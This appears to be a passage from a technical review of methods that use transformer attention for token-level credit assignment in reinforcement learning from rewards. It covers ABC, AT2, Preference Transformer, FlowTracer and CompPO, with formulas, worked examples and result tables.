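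AT2's coefficients can be negative, so a head that reliably attends to insults could lower the credit of the words it attends to. This would fix part of ABC's sign problem, but only if heads specialise in that way. AT2 also needs no human labels, because the deletions provide the training signal.

However, these tests were about explaining the text of language models, not the score of a reward model. To adapt AT2, a developer would predict the score after deletions instead of the probability of a text. This would take a one-time amount of compute equal to scoring 64,000 answers, or 4,000 of the 16-answer batches in Chan and colleagues' film-review task. The reward model's score is computed at a single position, so there would be only one row of attention per head, where AT2 averages over many. The coefficients might also become outdated as the policy's answers change during training.

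AT2's scores don't add up to the reward model's score, and rescaling them is risky when some are negative. If two tokens score 1 and −0.9, dividing each by their sum gives them shares of 10 and −9. It would be safer to use the scores unchanged as per-token rewards and add the rest of the reward model's score to the last token.

| Method | Credit for token $j$ | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
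| ABC | last-layer weight, averaged over heads | almost none |
| Vector length | length of weight × value vector | about one matrix multiplication per token |
| Attention rollout | last row of the product of all layers' weights | weights of all positions in all layers |
| AT2 | weights from all heads, each with a learned coefficient | under half a forward pass, after 64,000 passes once |

None of these corrections removes the bias that ABC introduces into PPO, because they all compute a token's credit from the finished answer.

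### Reward models with the weights built in

In an ordinary reward model, nothing makes the attention weights meaningful as shares of the score. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, designed a reward model in which the weights multiply a reward at each step and the products add up to the score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t, \qquad w_t = \frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H}\mathrm{softmax}_t\big(q_i\cdot k_1,\ldots,q_i\cdot k_H\big)$$

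The per-step reward $\hat r_t$ is a single number that depends on the first $t$ steps. The weight $w_t$ is the attention to step $t$ averaged over all $H$ steps, so it depends on the whole sequence. The scores then go into the Bradley-Terry formula as usual.

This design can give positive credit to some parts of a text and negative credit to others. Suppose a review has one sentence of praise, with a reward of 4 and a weight of 0.75, and one complaint, with a reward of −4 and a weight of 0.25. They contribute 3 and −1, so the score is 2. No feed-forward network or residual stream follows the attention step, so nothing else is added to the score.

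Kim and colleagues tested it on simulated robots instead of text. They watched pairs of three-second clips themselves and picked the better one, between 100 and 1,000 times per task. Then they trained an agent from recorded episodes, using rewards from the learned model. The table shows the agents' average scores, and the first column is for agents trained on the benchmark's true reward. The two reward models used for comparison add up the steps' rewards with equal weight. One scores each step in isolation, and the other uses a recurrent network.

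| Tasks | True reward | Isolated steps | Recurrent network | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 58.79 | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.37 | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 |
| Robot arm | 78.56 | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 |

In two examples from the maze, the weight spiked when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over.

These results provide little evidence about using the weights as credit, because Kim and colleagues gave the agent $\hat r_t$ without $w_t$ at each step. They list using the weights in reinforcement learning as future work. Their comparison also changes the network and the weighting together, without testing the same transformer with equal weights, so the gains could come from the transformer.

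The formula guarantees only that the products of weight and reward add up to the score, and many ways of dividing the score satisfy that. The last step's reward depends on the entire sequence, so a network could put nearly all the weight on that step and let $\hat r_H$ equal the score. It would fit people's preferences equally well, but its credit would again be a terminal reward. The zero point is also arbitrary again. Because the weights sum to one, adding 1 to every $\hat r_t$ adds 1 to every score and changes no preference. But it raises each step's contribution by $w_t$, so a small negative contribution can become positive.

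Rewarding the agent with $w_t\hat r_t$ at each step keeps the return equal to the score but brings back ABC's bias, because $w_t$ depends on later steps. Rewarding it with $\hat r_t$ alone avoids that bias but changes the objective. For example, the review above has a score of 2, but its unweighted rewards sum to 0. A bland review with two sentences that each have a reward of 1 has a score of 1 and an unweighted sum of 2. People would prefer the first review about 73% of the time, but an agent trained on $\hat r_t$ would learn to write the second.

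### ABC with the policy's attention

Chan and colleagues also tried two variants that take the weights from the policy. ABC-D averages the policy's attention over every step of generating the answer, and ABC-D2 uses its attention while predicting the last token. They reasoned that a capable language model has learned enough about sentences to give less attention to prepositions and filler. The weights also refer to the policy's own tokens, so the reward model can use any tokeniser, a practical advantage they do not mention.

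On the IMDb film reviews, both variants seemed to earn slightly more reward than uniform spreading. They seemed to earn about as much as the terminal reward, with less variation between runs. The curves overlapped a lot, and Chan and colleagues give no figures for them. ABC did clearly better. This suggests that the reward model's attention contains something useful that the policy's lacks, although that may just be a better distribution of credit over positions in the review.

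### Attention flow in GRPO

*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowTracer, a method that uses the policy's attention to find tokens that connect a question to its final answer. It treats the text as a network of pipes. The capacity $W_{ik}$ of the pipe from token $i$ to a later token $k$ is $k$'s attention to $i$, averaged over heads and the middle third of the layers.

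Many pipes lead nowhere, because the model writes things that the answer never uses. FlowTracer first works backwards from the answer to compute how much of each token's influence reaches it, then narrows each pipe accordingly:

$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k), \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

$h$ is 1 at the answer. After this step, the flow out of each token sums to one. FlowTracer then sends one unit of flow from the question to the answer and ranks the tokens by how much of it passes through them.

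Suppose the question leads to tokens A and B with capacity 0.5 each, and A leads to the answer with capacity 0.4 and B with capacity 0.1. Then $h$ is 0.4 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.25 for the question. The capacity from the question to A becomes 0.5 × 0.4/0.25 = 0.8 and the capacity to B becomes 0.2, so A carries four times as much flow as B even though the question's attention links to both are equal.

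FlowTracer multiplies GRPO's advantage by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens with the highest flow and leaves it unchanged for the rest. This requires one extra forward pass, which lengthened training steps by 2.1% to 4.5%. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3 and two length limits, in tokens.

| Tokens with extra weight | 4B, 1,000 | 4B, 8,000 | 8B, 1,000 | 8B, 8,000 |
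|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 37.1 | 44.8 | 39.4 | 50.3 |
| Random | 37.2 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 50.9 |
| Highest attention | 38.6 | 47.2 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| Highest flow | 39.4 | 48.6 | 43.4 | 52.5 |

Putting extra weight on 40% of tokens also makes the average update 20% larger, but the random row shows that this alone barely helped. Raw attention beat random choice in three of the four columns and tied in the last. Tracing the flow of attention improved results further in all four.

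Dong and colleagues also found that the flow was useful for ranking tokens but bad for deciding how much credit each should get. This limits what ABC can borrow, because ABC uses attention weights as amounts of credit. When they multiplied each token's advantage by its flow, the 4B model's average fell to 28.7, well below ordinary GRPO, because a few tokens have most of the flow. The results also depended on the share of tokens chosen. The 8B model scored 43.4 with 40% of the tokens, but about 40 with 20% or 60%. They compared these settings on the same benchmarks that supply the main results, so some of the lead may come from picking the best setting.

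The high-flow tokens are mostly punctuation, line breaks and recurring symbols. Attention on such tokens can be useful, since giving extra weight only to high-flow delimiters reached 38.8, close to the full method's 39.4, while giving it only to content words reached 37.6. In another test, Dong and colleagues stopped later text from attending to a fifth of the tokens and let the model write again. The final answer changed 45.9% of the time when the blocked tokens were high-flow, 29.5% when they were random and 14.9% when they were low-flow.

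This shows only that the later text depends on those tokens, not that writing the line break was a good decision, yet the extra weight reinforces that decision. With GRPO, FlowTracer avoids some of ABC's problems, because the arbitrary zero cancels when GRPO compares the answers' scores, and a weight of 1.5 never reverses the sign of an update. The main limit on applying FlowTracer to chatbots is that it needs a final answer to trace back from, which a helpful reply to an open question usually doesn't have.

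### Attention as a gate on later value

Shi, Kang and Zhu (2026), in *Let Credit Follow Computation*, leave the reward at the last token and change how credit travels back from it. Their method, CompPO, replaces the constant discount γ in GAE with a gate $\kappa_t$ that varies from token to token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \kappa_t V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\kappa_t\,\hat A_{t+1}$$

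The gate depends on how concentrated the policy's last-layer attention is at token $t$. If $a_{ti}$ is the weight on earlier position $i$ and there are $n_t$ such positions, then

$$H_t = \sum_i a_{ti}^2, \qquad c_t = \frac{\log(n_t H_t)}{\log n_t}, \qquad \kappa_t = 0.1 + 0.8\,\sigma\big(4(c_t - \tfrac12)\big)$$

If the attention weights on four earlier positions are all 0.25, $c_t$ is 0 and the gate is about 0.2. If they are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, $c_t$ is 0.77 and the gate is about 0.7. A token generated with focused attention therefore passes more of the later value back.

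CompPO also uses a small critic that reuses the policy's internal vectors and attention and adds less than 0.5% to the parameter count. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems with five random seeds and tested it on 500 held-out problems. Final accuracy was 61.4% with CompPO and 53.8% with GRPO. The search over learning rates and KL weights was the same for both methods. The variants below separate the effects of CompPO's parts.

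| Gate | Critic | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.61 | standard | 52.6% |
| From attention | standard | 55.2% |
| Constant 0.61 | new | 56.4% |
| From attention, shuffled among tokens | new | 58.7% |
| Average for that position in the answer | new | 59.7% |
| From attention | new | 61.4% |

The constant gate is 0.61, the average gate in the full method. With the new critic, the attention gate scored 5.0 points higher than the constant. A schedule that depends only on token position, not on the particular answer, gained 3.3 of those points. The remaining 1.7 depend on the actual attention at each token. Shuffled gates beat the constant by 2.3 points, so part of the gain comes from having gates that vary.

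On seven other benchmarks, CompPO averaged 61.7, compared with 57.5 for GRPO and 58.2 for the untrained model. But a single GRPO run with four times as many answers per update reached 60.2.

It is unclear how the early steps of a long solution get a useful signal with this method. With λ = 0.95 and an average gate, a surprise ten tokens later adds about 0.4% of its value to a token's credit, compared with 60% in ordinary PPO. The gate can't exceed about 0.8, so less than a billionth of the final reward reaches a token 100 tokens earlier, and solutions can be 16,000 tokens long. Shi and colleagues answer that the critic can still register a change in value at any token, but the critic learns from targets that the same gates have shrunk.

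The gate depends only on the text up to that point, which avoids ABC's problem of later tokens changing earlier rewards. It still alters the objective, because a token that leads to more focused attention lets more later value through. Shi and colleagues do not claim an unbiased gradient, and they write, "Nor do we claim that attention is causal token attribution." They treat concentration as a signal that takes little compute and whose usefulness experiments must show.

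### Controls that ABC lacks

Chan and colleagues did not train a policy with shuffled or position-only shares, the two controls that Shi and colleagues ran on CompPO's gate. Spreading credit uniformly cannot replace these controls because it removes both the information about which token gets the credit and the mix of large and small shares.

In CompPO, position alone recovered two thirds of the gate's gain, which suggests that the position-only control is the more demanding one. ABC's weights may also depend on position. For example, they may be high near the end of every answer or around the first full stop, whatever the words are. This could account for some or all of ABC's lead over uniform spreading on film reviews.

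P2T and DATC are the two methods that use the reward model's gradients. P2T has no shuffled control either, and DATC has a shuffled control but no position-only control. Running both controls for ABC would need only the existing code and a GPT-2 policy. Each control would take ten more runs to match the original film-review experiment.
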